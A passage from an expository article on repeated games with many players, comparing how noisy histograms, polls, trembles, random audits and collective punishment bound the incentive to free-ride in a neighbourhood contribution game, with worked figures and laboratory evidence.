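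The guarantees improve slowly with the number of players, n. When influence falls like 1/n, the most a player can gain by misbehaving is, up to further logarithmic factors, √(k log n)/n^(1/4) for general games with k actions and checked reports, and m^(3/4)·√(log n)/n^(1/4) for congestion games with m facilities and unchecked reports. The factor 1/n^(1/4) alone is 0.1 for 10,000 players and 0.01 for 100 million.

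The exponent ¼ comes from choosing ε to balance privacy against accuracy, because more noise makes reports more private but the computed equilibrium less accurate. In general games, the error of the equilibrium is roughly k/(ε√n), and the incentive to misbehave adds another ε. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at ε ≈ √k/n^(1/4). Kearns and colleagues also prove that, in games with two actions, no jointly private algorithm with a fixed ε can guarantee an error much smaller than 1/√(n log n). Their own algorithm has an error of about 1/√n at a fixed ε, so its accuracy can improve only a little. They conclude that a substantially more exact mediator would have to use different techniques.

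## 2014 to 2022: How the kind of noise sets the rate

Pai and colleagues bound the gap by (δ / (1 − δ))·(ε + γ). For a public histogram with Gaussian noise, this bound contains a factor of √(log n). The factor comes from the way differential privacy measures noise, and it disappears with total variation distance. Total variation distance also makes it easier to compare a noisy histogram with other signals, such as a poll or an exact count of actions when players sometimes act by mistake. Depending on the signal, the gap shrinks like 1/n, like 1/√n, or not at all.

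### One distance instead of two parameters

Let d be the largest total variation distance that one player can cause in the public signal by switching actions, whatever the others do. In the proof of the basic theorem, punishment can then cost a deviating player at most δ·d, so in every round of a perfect public equilibrium the gap is at most

η = (δ / (1 − δ)) · d.

This is the basic theorem with ε = 0 and γ = d. For a single signal, the bound from the distance is never worse than the bound from the two parameters, because d ≤ ε + γ for every pair (ε, γ) that the signal satisfies. The distance at a particular profile is enough to exclude that profile.

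The sources below give d for one noisy number, for a random sample and for players who tremble. We extended this to a whole histogram and calculated the gaps and all the figures for the contribution game ourselves.

### Normal noise

The histogram again has an independent normal error of standard deviation σ on each share. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

1. When one player switches, the centre of the distribution moves by √2/n, as before. Errors at right angles to this movement have the same distribution before and after, so only the error along the line between the two centres matters. It is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ.
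2. The event that best separates the two cases is that the announcement lies nearer to the old centre than to the new one. Its probability is Φ(1/(√2·nσ)) if the player has not switched, and 1 minus this number if she has.
3. The distance is therefore d = 2Φ(1/(√2·nσ)) − 1, which is at most 0.564/(nσ) and very close to it unless nσ is small.

The formula in step 3 is the one that Ghazi and Issa (2023), in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*, give for any statistic with normal noise. The gap is thus at most

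η = (δ / (1 − δ)) · 0.564/(nσ).

With 10,000 neighbours, σ = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, the new bound on the gap is 0.010, while the old bound, the sum of ε and γ, is 0.11. Full contribution requires a gap of 0.2. At δ = 0.9, the new bound rules out full contribution when there are at least 508 neighbours, compared with about 5,400 for the old bound. At δ = 0.99, the new bound rules it out when there are at least 5,586.

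The logarithm came from rare announcements. If an announcement lies z standard deviations from the centre in the direction of the shift, one player's switch changes its probability density by a factor of about e^(μz), where μ = √2/(nσ). The parameter ε must be large enough that e^ε is at least this factor for all announcements except a set with a probability of about γ. With γ = 1/n, this includes values of z up to roughly √(2 ln n). The total variation distance has no such logarithm because it averages over all announcements, and the average size of z is about 0.8 for any n.

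Choosing a different pair of ε and γ does not help. *Private Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimation via Hellinger Distance Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that, for normal noise, the smallest possible γ at ε = 0 is exactly the total variation distance, and that no finite ε brings γ down to zero. In the example with 10,000 neighbours, the smallest γ is 0.0011 at ε = 0 and 0.00004 at ε = 0.005, so ε + γ is more than four times as large for the second pair.

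Pai and colleagues preferred two parameters because distances add up quickly when players see many signals. Calculating one distance for all the signals together avoids this problem. A hundred independent histograms with σ = 0.05 give the players as much information as one with σ = 0.005, so d grows tenfold rather than a hundredfold. Ghazi and Issa prove an exact rule for combining signals that tracks both the privacy parameters and the distance. Under this rule, a hundred signals with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0 have a joint distance of at most about 0.004. The theorem by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan gave ε + γ = 0.038 for the same signals.

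With σ = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, the rule of permanently stopping contributions after an alarm sustains full contribution among up to 88 neighbours, if the alarm cutoff is chosen optimally. The sharper bound shows that no perfect public equilibrium can sustain it among 508 or more. Neither result settles whether a better scheme could sustain it among 89 to 507.

### Laplace noise

A *Laplace* error of scale b has a density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), so large errors are more common than under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, √2·b. Moving the centre by t changes the density by a factor of at most e^(t/b) everywhere, including far out, so γ can be zero. One player's switch moves two shares by 1/n each, which gives

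ε = 2/(nb) and γ = 0.

The basic theorem then gives a gap of order 1/n without a logarithm, but the constant is about four times too large. A general bound that Ghazi and Issa use removes one factor of two, since it limits the distance for a signal with γ = 0 to at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or about ε/2. The other factor of two disappears because the two shares have independent errors. For nearly every announcement, the switch multiplies the density of each share by e^(1/(nb)) or its inverse, depending on which side of the centre that share's error falls. The two factors cancel in half of all cases, so the distance is about 1/(2nb), a quarter of ε.

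Laplace noise with b = 0.035 has the same standard deviation as normal noise with σ = 0.05. The distance is about 14.1/n for the Laplace noise and 11.3/n for the normal noise, so Laplace noise of the same size hides a player slightly less well. At δ = 0.9, the distance rules out full contribution when there are at least 637 neighbours, while the bound with ε rules it out only when there are at least 2,546.

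The parameter ε also does not depend on how often the public sees the signal. Suppose the clerk tosses a coin each year to decide whether to publish the noisy histogram. A published histogram is as informative about a refusal as before, so ε stays the same. But the distance falls by half, and the bound on the gap falls with it.

### A poll

The clerk can instead ask a random sample of m players each round and publish exactly what they did, with no added error. A player can affect the announcement only if she is in the sample, which happens with probability m/n, so d is at most m/n, as Pai and colleagues note. Ghazi and Issa show more generally that sampling m players out of n multiplies the distance of any signal by m/n, and that this factor cannot be improved.

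The gap therefore goes to zero only if m grows more slowly than n. At δ = 0.9, a poll of 100 players gives a gap of 0.09 when n is 10,000 and 0.009 when n is 100,000. A poll of 1% of the players gives a gap of 0.09 for any n at the same δ.

The neighbours can in fact use a poll of a fixed percentage to sustain cooperation on a street of any length. Suppose that all of them contribute until a poll turns up someone who did not, and then stop for good. There are no false alarms, and a refusal triggers an alarm with probability m/n. Full contribution is then an equilibrium if

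m/n ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ),

which is 3.7% at δ = 0.9. On a street of 10,000, a poll of 371 is enough, and the bound on the gap excludes full contribution for polls of up to 222.

The clerk must draw a new sample each year. If the clerk always asks the same people and everyone knows who they are, the poll can give only those people a reason to contribute. Nobody else would contribute, and at δ = 0.9 those polled would benefit from contributing only if they made up at least about 28% of the neighbours.

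Sampling error resembles other noise, but its size depends on what the players do. If half of 10,000 neighbours contribute, the share found by a poll of 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.05. One neighbour's switch then causes a distance of only 0.0008, about the same as when the clerk publishes the share of contributors with a normal error of standard deviation 0.05. If everybody contributes, the poll has no sampling error, so a single refusal in the sample shows that someone switched, and the distance is the full m/n = 0.01.

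If the clerk also adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each share in the poll, the bound doesn't depend on the poll size m. A sampled player who switches actions moves two shares by 1/m each, which changes the distribution of the published poll by at most 0.564/(mσ) in total variation distance. The chance of being sampled is m/n, so the overall bound is 0.564/(nσ), the same as for a noisy histogram of all n players.

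### An exact count of actions that went astray

Now suppose that the public sees exactly how many players took each action, but each player trembles, meaning that with probability τ her intended action is replaced by one of the k actions chosen at random. Peretz and colleagues calculated the largest influence λ that any anonymous game can have when its players tremble this way. Payoffs can be any function of the counts with values between 0 and 1. An opponent has the most influence on a player when she is paid 1 if the counts fall in the set whose probability the opponent's switch changes most, and 0 otherwise. The switch then changes her expected payoff by exactly the total variation distance between the distributions of the counts with and without it. The formula for λ is therefore also a formula for d, but it must be applied with n + 1 players, because the public counts include all n players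 while the counts that affect a player's payoff leave her out.

For three or more actions, the result is

d = (1 − τ) · Pr(S is 0 or 1 after n − 1 steps) ≈ (1 − τ)·√(k/(πnτ)).

Here S is a random walk that starts at 0. At each step it goes up by one with probability τ/k, down by one with probability τ/k, and otherwise stays where it is. The approximation is good when nτ/k is large.

The proof compares two versions of the same round. One player intends action 1 in version A and action 2 in version B, while everyone else's intentions stay the same.

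1. With probability τ the player trembles, and then her intention makes no difference. This gives the factor 1 − τ. From here on, she takes action 1 in version A and action 2 in version B.
2. Go through the other n − 1 players one at a time, and let the same players tremble in both versions. If a tremble leads to action 1 in version A, let it lead to action 2 in version B, and the other way round. Any other tremble leads to the same action in both. Actions 1 and 2 are equally likely in a tremble, so each version taken alone still has the right probabilities.
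3. At the start, version A is one ahead in action 1 and version B is one ahead in action 2. A tremble to action 2 in version A, which goes to action 1 in version B, makes the counts equal. A tremble the other way round widens the difference. Let S be the number of trembles of the first kind minus the number of the second kind. It moves exactly like the random walk above, and the counts agree once S reaches 1.
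4. From that point on, let all remaining players do the same in both versions, trembles included. The final counts then differ only if S never reached 1. No event can have probabilities in the two versions that differ by more than the probability of this.
5. Once the walk has reached 1, it is as likely to end above 1 as below it. The probability that it has reached 1 is therefore twice the probability of ending above 1, plus the probability of ending at 1. Because the walk is symmetric around 0, this equals 1 minus the probability of ending at 0 or 1.

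Step 2 is a *coupling*, a way of running two random processes on the same random draws so that they agree as often as possible. Step 5 is the reflection principle for random walks.

To show that this upper bound is exact, Peretz and colleagues have all the other players intend action 3, so that they play actions 1 and 2 only by trembling. The number of others on action 1 minus the number on action 2 then has the same distribution as S. The player adds one to this difference if she takes action 1 and subtracts one if she takes action 2. Switching from action 2 to action 1 therefore raises the probability that the total is positive by exactly the probability that S is 0 or 1.

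With 10,000 players, three actions and τ = 0.1, about 333 of the other players land on each of actions 1 and 2. The difference between these two counts has a standard deviation of 26. A player who switches between the two actions changes the difference by two, and d is 0.028.

With two actions there is no third one to which everybody else can go. The distance is then the probability of the most likely count among the others, multiplied by 1 − τ, and

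d ≈ (1 − τ) / √(πnτ(1 − τ/2)).

For 10,000 players and τ = 0.1, this is 0.016. If the number of other players is even, Peretz and colleagues also have an exact expression. The worst case is an even split of intentions, where the probability of the most likely count equals the probability that two independent binomial variables are equal. For odd numbers they have close upper and lower bounds.

Earlier, *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart, 2016) bounded the same influence by k^(9/2)/√(nτ), up to logarithmic factors. It showed that the counts are close to a rounded multivariate normal distribution, then compared two such distributions. The bound has the right dependence on n and τ, but the normal approximation makes it loose when there are many actions. Even for three actions, k^(9/2) is about 140, while √k is about 1.7. The coupling proof uses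 no normal approximation until its last line.

The players' trembles largely cancel out, so they hide one player less well than a fixed error in the announcement does. Among 10,000 neighbours with τ = 0.1, the number of contributors typically differs from its mean by about 22 people, while an error of σ = 0.05 in a published share amounts to 500 people.

In the contribution game, trembles also reduce a neighbour's gain from deciding not to contribute, from 0.2 to 0.2·(1 − τ), because her decision takes effect only if she does not tremble. The same factor appears in d, so it cancels. With τ = 0.1, the bound rules out full contribution once there are about 6,800 neighbours at δ = 0.9, or about 821,000 at δ = 0.99. The factor δ/(1 − δ) is eleven times as large at δ = 0.99 as at 0.9, so offsetting it takes eleven times as many players if the gap shrinks like 1/n, and 121 times as many if it shrinks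 like 1/√n.

### The signals compared

The table gives the bound on the gap at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.99, the bound is eleven times as large. The last column gives the number of neighbours at or above which the bound rules out full contribution.

| What the public sees | Distance d | Gap, n = 1,000 | Gap, n = 10,000 | Gap, n = 100,000 | Excluded from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram, normal error, σ = 0.05 | 11.3/n | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 508 |
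| Histogram, Laplace error of the same standard deviation | 14.1/n | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.0013 | 637 |
| Poll of 100 players | 100/n | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.0090 | 4,501 |
| Poll of 1% of the players | 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | any number |
| Exact count, τ = 0.1, two actions | 1.65/√n | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.047 | about 6,800 |
| Exact count, τ = 0.1, three actions | 2.78/√n | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.079 | – |
| Exact count, no trembles | 1 | none | none | none | never |

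Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 0.9 excludes almost nothing. Without trembles, the formula gives a bound of 9 for an exact count, which excludes nothing.

### How small the noise may become

The gap can still close if the noise shrinks as the population grows. With normal errors, the distance is about 0.564/(nσ), so the gap goes to zero whenever σ is large compared with 1/n. Suppose σ = 1/√n, which is 0.05 for 400 players and 0.001 for a million. The announcement becomes more accurate as n grows, but at δ = 0.9 the gap still falls from 0.051 for 10,000 players to 0.005 for a million. Trembles produce an error of the same order in the shares, which is why they give the rate 1/√n.

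If σ falls as fast as 1/n, the error stays at a fixed number of people as n grows, and the gap stops shrinking. For example, if a clerk publishes two counts that are each off by about 50 people, however long the street, the gap is 0.10 when δ = 0.9. A gap that size rules out full contribution in the contribution game, where the stake is 0.2, but would not in a game with a stake of 0.05.

One can therefore state the condition for the contribution game without mentioning n. At δ = 0.9, the bound excludes full contribution once the best estimate of the number of contributors has a normal error of more than 18 people. At δ = 0.99, the threshold is 197 people. A histogram with σ = 0.05 reaches the 18-person threshold at 508 neighbours, because each of the two counts is then off by 25 people and averaging them reduces the error to 18. Trembles with τ = 0.1 reach it at about 6,800 neighbours.

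The standard deviation is a reliable guide only if the error spreads smoothly over many neighbouring values. Suppose the clerk counts exactly but forgets, with probability ½, to add a subtotal of 50. The error has a standard deviation of 25 people. With 1,000 neighbours, the announcement is 1,000 or 950 if everybody contributes, and 999 or 949 if one refuses. No announcement can occur in both cases, so d is 1, and the neighbours can cooperate as if they saw the exact count.

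Rounding alone does not rule out cooperation either. Suppose the clerk publishes the exact share of contributors rounded to the nearest 10%, with 95% rounded up. If 950 of 1,000 neighbours contribute, the public sees 100%, but if any one of them drops out, it sees 90%. If all 950 would stop contributing for good after an announcement of 90%, none of them wants to drop out as long as δ is at least 0.27, even though the signal has only eleven possible values. Adding a smooth error to the share before rounding would remove this equilibrium in a large population.

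The error must also be new in every round, as Pai and colleagues assume when they let the signal depend only on the current actions. If a clerk's list is wrong by the same 40 people every year, the neighbours learn the size of the error in the first year they all contribute. After that, any change in the announcement reveals a refusal, however large the error is.

For trembling players, the bound is far from what the neighbours can achieve with simple alarms. At τ = 0.02 and δ = 0.9, it rules out full contribution only with about 32,600 neighbours or more, whereas the rule of stopping for good after an alarm works for at most about 800. One reason is that the bound ignores the losses from false alarms. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that all earlier results of this kind limit incentives one period at a time, and that a limit over the whole game is much tighter when players are patient.

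## 2021 to 2026: Patience, information and group size

In the folk theorem, δ approaches 1 while n is fixed, whereas in the bounds on the gap, n grows while δ is fixed. Neither limit shows which result better describes a real group, whose size and patience are both fixed.

Patience matters relative to group size. Suppose n players are paired at random each round. A player meets any particular other player about once in n rounds, and (1 − δ)n measures how long this wait is relative to her patience. With δ = 0.99, it is 0.1 in a group of ten and 10 in a group of a thousand, so the same person is patient in the small group and impatient in the large one. Sugaya and Wolitzky give this interpretation in the April 2026 version of *Repeated Games with Many Players*, forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*. They let n, δ and signal quality vary together and ask which combinations permit cooperation.

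### Incentives averaged over the whole game

Their answer builds on a companion paper, *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023). The theorem of Pai and colleagues limits the gap in every round and contains the factor δ/(1 − δ), which is 99 at δ = 0.99. The companion paper replaces this factor with its square root, about 10, by limiting only the average gap over the whole game, with each round weighted as it is in the players' payoffs.

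They measure how visible a deviation is by its *χ²-divergence*. For each possible signal, take the difference between its probability with and without the deviation, square it, and divide by the probability without the deviation. The sum over all signals is χ². Let V be the variance of the player's one-round payoff over the course of the game. In every Nash equilibrium, the average gain from any fixed way of deviating is then at most

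√( (δ/(1 − δ)) · χ² · V ).

To see where the square root comes from, suppose the neighbours review one member of the group every T rounds, and her future depends on how many good signals she has collected. With δ = 0.99, a review only matters to her now if it comes within roughly 100 rounds, so T can be at most of order 1/(1 − δ). The number of good signals varies by chance with a standard deviation of order √T, so a single signal decides the outcome with a probability of order 1/√T, which is √(1 − δ) when T is of order 1/(1 − δ). One round's gain has weight 1 − δ, so the review can deter gains of order √(1 − δ)/(1 − δ), or 1/√(1 − δ). If the neighbours let one round decide everything, the incentive in that round would be much stronger, but the other rounds would count for less.

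The proof turns this into a budget for variance.

1. A deviation that gains g in a round is unprofitable only if the player's future payoff varies enough with that round's signal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance this signal causes in her future payoff must be at least ((1 − δ)/δ)² · g²/χ².
2. Each round's signal adds fresh variance of this kind to that from earlier rounds. The only thing that can absorb it is variation in the payoffs that the player actually receives. If the incentives were too strong on average, the variance of her future payoff would grow without limit, which is impossible for payoffs between 0 and 1.
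3. In the limit of many rounds, the average of g²/χ² is therefore at most (δ/(1 − δ))·V. The ratio g²/χ² is a convex function of how people play, so the same inequality holds for the average gain and the average χ², and taking square roots gives the bound.

The theorem holds no matter who sees the signal, even if only a mediator sees it and privately tells each player what to do. However, Sugaya and Wolitzky note that their method does not improve the bound for any single round, where only the older factor δ/(1 − δ) is available.

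### What the sharper bound does to the contribution game

Take 1,000 neighbours with δ = 0.99 who see a histogram with a normal error of σ = 0.05 on each share. The round-by-round bound on the gap is 1.12, which excludes nothing. For normal errors, one player's switch has

χ² = e^(2/(nσ)²) − 1,

which is 0.0008 here. The variance of a payoff between 0 and 1 is at most ¼, so the average gap is at most √(99 · 0.0008 · ¼) = 0.14. (*Repeated Games with Many Players* uses a simpler version of the bound, with the range of payoffs in place of their standard deviation, and this gives 0.28.) If the clerk rounds the noisy shares before publishing them, χ² can only fall.

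An average gap of 0.14 would still let the neighbours contribute 70% of the time, since a neighbour gains 0.2 by each refusal. But with this game's actual χ² and V, the theorem rules out much more.

1. Let p be the average probability with which a neighbour contributes. If she refuses whenever she was supposed to contribute, she gains 0.2p on average. The signal changes only in rounds in which she would have contributed, so the average χ² of this deviation is 0.0008p.
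2. The theorem then says that (0.2p)² is at most 99 · 0.0008p · V, or 0.04p ≤ 0.079·V.
3. V can be large only if people contribute. When nobody does, everyone gets 0.2, and V is at most the average squared distance of the payoff from 0.2. If a share y of the neighbours contribute in some round, this squared distance, averaged over all neighbours, is at most 0.36y.
4. Let P be the average of p over all neighbours. Averaging step 2 over them gives 0.04P ≤ 0.079 · 0.36 · P = 0.029P. This is true only if P = 0.

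Therefore, no Nash equilibrium of this repeated game contains any contributions. Even small contributions are impossible in equilibrium, because the rewards that could motivate them shrink as the contributions do.

The same steps work when the public sees an exact count and the players tremble. One player's switch then gives a χ² of (1 − τ)²/(nv), where v = (τ/2)(1 − τ/2). At τ = 0.1, this χ² is about 17/n. The table shows how many neighbours it takes for each bound to rule out full contribution.

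| What the public sees | δ | Round-by-round bound | Whole-game bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram, normal error, σ = 0.05 | 0.9 | 508 | 256 |
| Histogram, normal error, σ = 0.05 | 0.99 | 5,586 | 845 |
| Exact count, τ = 0.1 | 0.9 | about 6,800 | about 1,400 |
| Exact count, τ = 0.1 | 0.99 | about 821,000 | about 15,000 |

The improvement is greatest for patient players, and it narrows the range of group sizes that the round-by-round bound left undecided. At δ = 0.9, a rule that everyone stops contributing for good after an alarm sustains full contribution among up to 88 neighbours who see the noisy histogram, but no scheme can sustain it among 256 or more.

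With the noisy histogram, contributions are possible only if δ/(1 − δ) is at least about (nσ)²/18. For 1,000 neighbours, δ must be at least 0.993, and for 10,000 it must be at least 0.99993. A group of any fixed size meets the condition if it is patient enough, as the folk theorem requires, but at any fixed δ the condition fails once the group is large enough.

The theorem requires every signal to have positive probability whatever the players do. An exact poll of players who never tremble violates this. If everybody contributes, a report of a refusal has probability zero, so χ² is infinite and the bound places no limit on incentives. It should not place one here, because polling a fixed percentage of players can sustain contributions in a group of any size.

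Sugaya and Wolitzky compare the bound with what players can achieve in a two-player prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds, where each player produces her own noisy public signal. For payoffs within 10% of full cooperation, the theorem requires χ² to be at least twice the discount rate 1 − δ, while the scheme they construct needs it to be about 340 times as large. Both conditions depend on the ratio of χ² to 1 − δ, so the theorem correctly describes the trade-off between patience and monitoring, but there is a wide gap between the constants.

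### How much a signal can reveal about everyone

χ² describes how visible one player is. To compare whole monitoring systems, Sugaya and Wolitzky use *channel capacity*, a measure from information theory. It is based on *mutual information*, the amount by which seeing the signal reduces uncertainty about the players' actions, with uncertainty measured as entropy. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. If a clerk reports the choice correctly 90% of the time, the entropy left after seeing the report is about 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. The capacity C is the largest mutual information that any pattern of play can produce.

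Suppose now that a thousand neighbours each contribute or don't, and consider three signals:

- an alarm that is either on or off has a capacity of at most ln 2 = 0.69, whatever triggers it;
- a count of contributors has 1,001 possible values, so its capacity is at most ln 1,001 = 6.9;
- a list showing what each neighbour did has a capacity of up to 1,000 · ln 2 = 693.

On a street of a million, the limits are 0.69 for the first, 13.8 for the second and about 693,000 for the list.

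In the model, each player's action produces an individual outcome, such as the action she really takes after a possible tremble. The outcomes are independent, and the signal depends only on them. Let π be the smallest probability that any outcome can have. With two actions and tremble probability τ, this is τ/2. The main theorem says that in every Nash equilibrium the gap, averaged over the players and over the whole game, is at most

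√( (δ/(1 − δ)) · (C/n) ) · κ, where κ = √2 · (1 − 2π)/π,

if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. When (1 − δ)n/C is large, play is therefore nearly myopic on average. For a fixed δ, the neighbours need a signal whose capacity grows in proportion to n. Since C is at most the logarithm of the number of signal values, this logarithm must grow in proportion to n too.

Two inequalities connect C to the bound on incentives.

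The first inequality bounds one player's χ² by κ² times the mutual information between her own outcome and the signal. Her action affects the signal only through her outcome, so if a deviation changes the signal a lot, the signal must reveal a lot about her outcome. The inequality requires π > 0. If a player never trembles, everyone who knows the equilibrium already knows her outcome, and an alarm could react strongly to a deviation while carrying no information in equilibrium.

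The second states that the mutual information between each player's outcome and the signal, summed over all players, is at most C. This bound relies on the outcomes being independent. If the same coin determined everyone's outcome, announcing the result would reveal all n outcomes, and the sum would be n · ln 2 although C is only ln 2. When outcomes are independent, the more a signal reveals about one player, the less it can reveal about the others. The sum can also be less than C. For example, it is zero if each player tosses a fair coin to decide whether to contribute and the signal shows only whether the number of contributors is odd.

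Together, the inequalities imply that the players' average χ² is at most κ²C/n. The result then follows from the companion theorem, because an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average.

Because the capacity theorem is general, its constants are large. At τ = 0.1, κ is 25, and at τ = 0.02 it is 139. Suppose the public sees an on/off alarm and τ = 0.1. At δ = 0.9, the capacity theorem rules out everybody nearly always contributing on streets of about 125,000 or more, while the older bound on pivotal players, used round by round, rules it out from 21,000. At δ = 0.999, the thresholds are about 14 million for the capacity theorem and 263 million for the older bound. The capacity theorem is stronger for patient players, but for a histogram with a known error it is better to calculate χ² directly.

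The average gap can be small even when one player's gap is large. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller who chooses between high and low quality and many buyers who decide whether to buy. If the seller provides high quality and everyone buys, only the seller could gain by deviating, so the average gap is of order 1/n. The theorem rightly never excludes this outcome, because one bit per round about the seller can sustain it for any number of buyers. In the contribution game, every player gains the same amount by deviating, so each player's gap equals the average.

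If groups of K players share the same noise, the theorem still holds with KC in place of C. If a single shock, such as a storm, can affect everyone's contribution at once, K equals n and the bound no longer shrinks as the population grows. It is an open question whether some version of the theorem holds when independence fails less severely.

### Auditing a few people at random

Can neighbours really cooperate if C is large enough? Suppose that after each round the clerk publishes, with probability q for each neighbour independently, her name and what she did. The capacity of this signal is at most qn · ln 2. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for such random audits. As long as

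(1 − δ) · ln n / q

is small enough, the players can reach any payoffs that lie well inside the set of feasible payoffs that are at least as good for everyone as the equilibria of the stage game. In terms of capacity, cooperation is impossible if (1 − δ)n/C is large, and possible with audits if (1 − δ)n · ln(n)/C is small. The two conditions differ only by the factor ln n, apart from constants.

If the clerk audits 1% of the street (q = 0.01), ln n / q is about 690 for a thousand neighbours and 1,380 for a million, so the longer street requires only half the discount rate.

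The audits are useful because the neighbours can punish or reward one person at a time. In the contribution game they cannot exclude any one neighbour from the benefit, but they can excuse some neighbours from contributing in some rounds and expect others to contribute every time. A neighbour with a good record gets more rounds off.

The proof divides the rounds into blocks of length proportional to 1/(1 − δ). At the start of each block, a public lottery draws a target payoff for each neighbour, and everyone then plays to deliver these targets. During the block, each audit changes the audited neighbour's balance. With τ = 0.1, for example, she could gain 1 point if the audit finds a contribution and lose 19 if it does not. A neighbour who means to contribute succeeds 95% of the time, so her balance stays the same on average. One who refuses loses about 18 points per audit on average. At the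 end of the block, each neighbour's balance shifts the odds in the next lottery.

This breaks down if someone's balance becomes so extreme that the next lottery can no longer reflect it. She then has no reason to contribute for the rest of the block, and the others have to change their play. The probability that this happens to a given neighbour falls exponentially in q/(1 − δ). The probability that it happens to any of n neighbours is at most n times as large, and the condition on ln n keeps it small. Each balance depends only on that neighbour's own audits, so nobody can gain by pushing someone else's balance over the limit.

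Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's proof of the folk theorem does not work here, because it changes every player's future payoff slightly after each signal. When n is large, these small changes add up to a large change in the payoff vector. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, the method needs (1 − δ)n/q² to be small, which is a far stricter condition when there are a million neighbours.

Their own theorem assumes that the signal consists of a separate, independent signal about each player, and they do not know whether it holds for other kinds of signal. It also requires that no player's gain from deviating grows with n. This condition fails when firms compete on price in a market that grows in proportion to the number of firms, because a firm that undercuts the rest wins the whole market.

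### Why collective punishment fails

Hume's neighbours deter each other from shirking by the threat of "the abandoning of the whole project", which punishes everybody. The standard example of such a scheme is a cartel that threatens a price war. Sugaya and Wolitzky analyse these schemes as *co-linear equilibria*, in which the players' future payoffs always move together in fixed proportions. They prove that play in these equilibria is nearly myopic on average unless 1/(1 − δ) grows roughly exponentially with n.

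The best collective scheme is a *tail test*, which punishes everybody if the number of failures to contribute reaches a cutoff. The contribution game shows why patience has to grow so quickly. The condition for stopping contributions after an alarm implies that one refusal must raise the probability of an alarm by at least a third of the probability of a false alarm, however patient the neighbours are.

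Suppose that τ = 0.02, so that 1% of contributions fail by accident. As the cutoff rises above the average number of failures, one neighbour's effect on the probability of an alarm grows relative to the probability of a false alarm. In a large population, this ratio reaches one third when the cutoff is about a third above the average. With 100,000 neighbours, the cutoff must therefore be roughly 1,330 failures, when 1,000 are normal. False alarms are then extremely rare, but so are the occasions on which one refusal determines whether the alarm goes off, so only an extremely patient player would care about the risk.

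| Neighbours | Expected accidents per round | Discount rate 1 − δ must be at most |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.00005 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10⁻²⁶ |

C does not appear in the general theorem because better information does not help. Even if the clerk publishes the name of everyone who failed to contribute, a punishment that affects all neighbours equally can depend only on the number of names.

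Random audits are so much more effective because they identify who failed to contribute. When everybody means to contribute, an exact count of n trembling neighbours and an audit of each neighbour with probability 1/n give the same χ² of (1 − τ)²/(nv), so by this measure one refusal is equally visible in either signal. But the count shows only that someone failed, so any punishment also falls on those who contributed, whereas after an audit the neighbours can punish the one who was found out. The folk theorem for audits holds even if C is far too small to monitor everyone in every round.

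Large groups that do cooperate seem to work this way. Sugaya and Wolitzky point to Quebec's federation of maple syrup producers, a government-sanctioned cartel whose more than 7,000 members make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. The federation monitors its members' sales, and those who break the rules can face searches, fines, loss of their syrup and finally loss of their farm. It does not rely on the threat of a price war.

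### Histograms and ratings

If the error has a fixed size, a noisy histogram has little capacity however many players there are. The signal depends on the players only through the share choosing each action, and adding players does not let the public read a share more precisely. With two actions and σ = 0.05, the capacity is at most 2.7, whether there are a hundred neighbours or a hundred million. The capacity per neighbour, C/n, therefore falls like 1/n. Sugaya and Wolitzky reach the same conclusion for market prices, the level of a shared fish stock and the output of a team.

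Suppose instead that every neighbour gets a public rating after each round, and each rating is correct 90% of the time. Each rating has a capacity of at most 0.37, so n ratings have at most 0.37n, and C/n stays the same on a street of any length. One neighbour's refusal produces a χ² of 7 in her own rating, compared with 0.0008 in the histogram for a thousand neighbours. eBay and Airbnb ratings are signals of this kind. Meetings in pairs where each player sees what her partner did also work this way, because n players then make n separate observations per round.

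The contribution game is equally anonymous in both cases, but the public can connect an action with a name in only one of them. Because of that connection, the bounds on the gap need not hold for a large group.

### Group size in the laboratory

In *Money and Trust among Strangers* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2013), cooperation declined with group size. In the experiment, 448 Purdue University undergraduates played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 32 for an indefinite number of rounds. In each round the computer paired them, and one member of each pair could give the other a gift. The experimenters kept the potential gains and the ability to monitor others the same for all group sizes. Without any form of money, players gave gifts 71% of the time in pairs, but only 28% of the time in groups of 32. The experimenters attribute this mainly to the lower chance of meeting the same partner twice in a row,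 which fell from 100% to 3.2%, and to the difficulty of agreeing on a common rule in a larger and more varied group. In a second condition, players could use worthless tokens. About half of those who could help then did so in exchange for a token, while free gifts almost disappeared. By contrast, *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?* (Artinger and Vulkan, 2016) found about the same overall level of cooperation in online groups of 4 to 100 people. Neither experiment tests the theorems about noisy histograms. In the first, payoffs came from meetings in pairs, not from a count of everyone's actions, and monitoring did not change with group size. A test would have to vary the noise in a published count and the players' patience along with the size of the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest another test, which is to check whether targeted punishments work much better than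 collective ones in large groups even when the public learns very little about each member.

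## 2007 to 2026: Payoffs that jump, and the cost of finding an equilibrium

When payoffs change smoothly with the shares of players choosing each action, a one-shot anonymous game has an approximate equilibrium in fixed actions, with a gap of order 1/n. But if payoffs can jump when a single player switches actions, such an equilibrium may not exist, however large the population. Nash's theorem still guarantees an exact equilibrium in mixed strategies, but the players' mixtures may be complicated and may take too long to compute. In these games, one therefore accepts a gap in exchange for simple strategies or fast computation.

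### The party game

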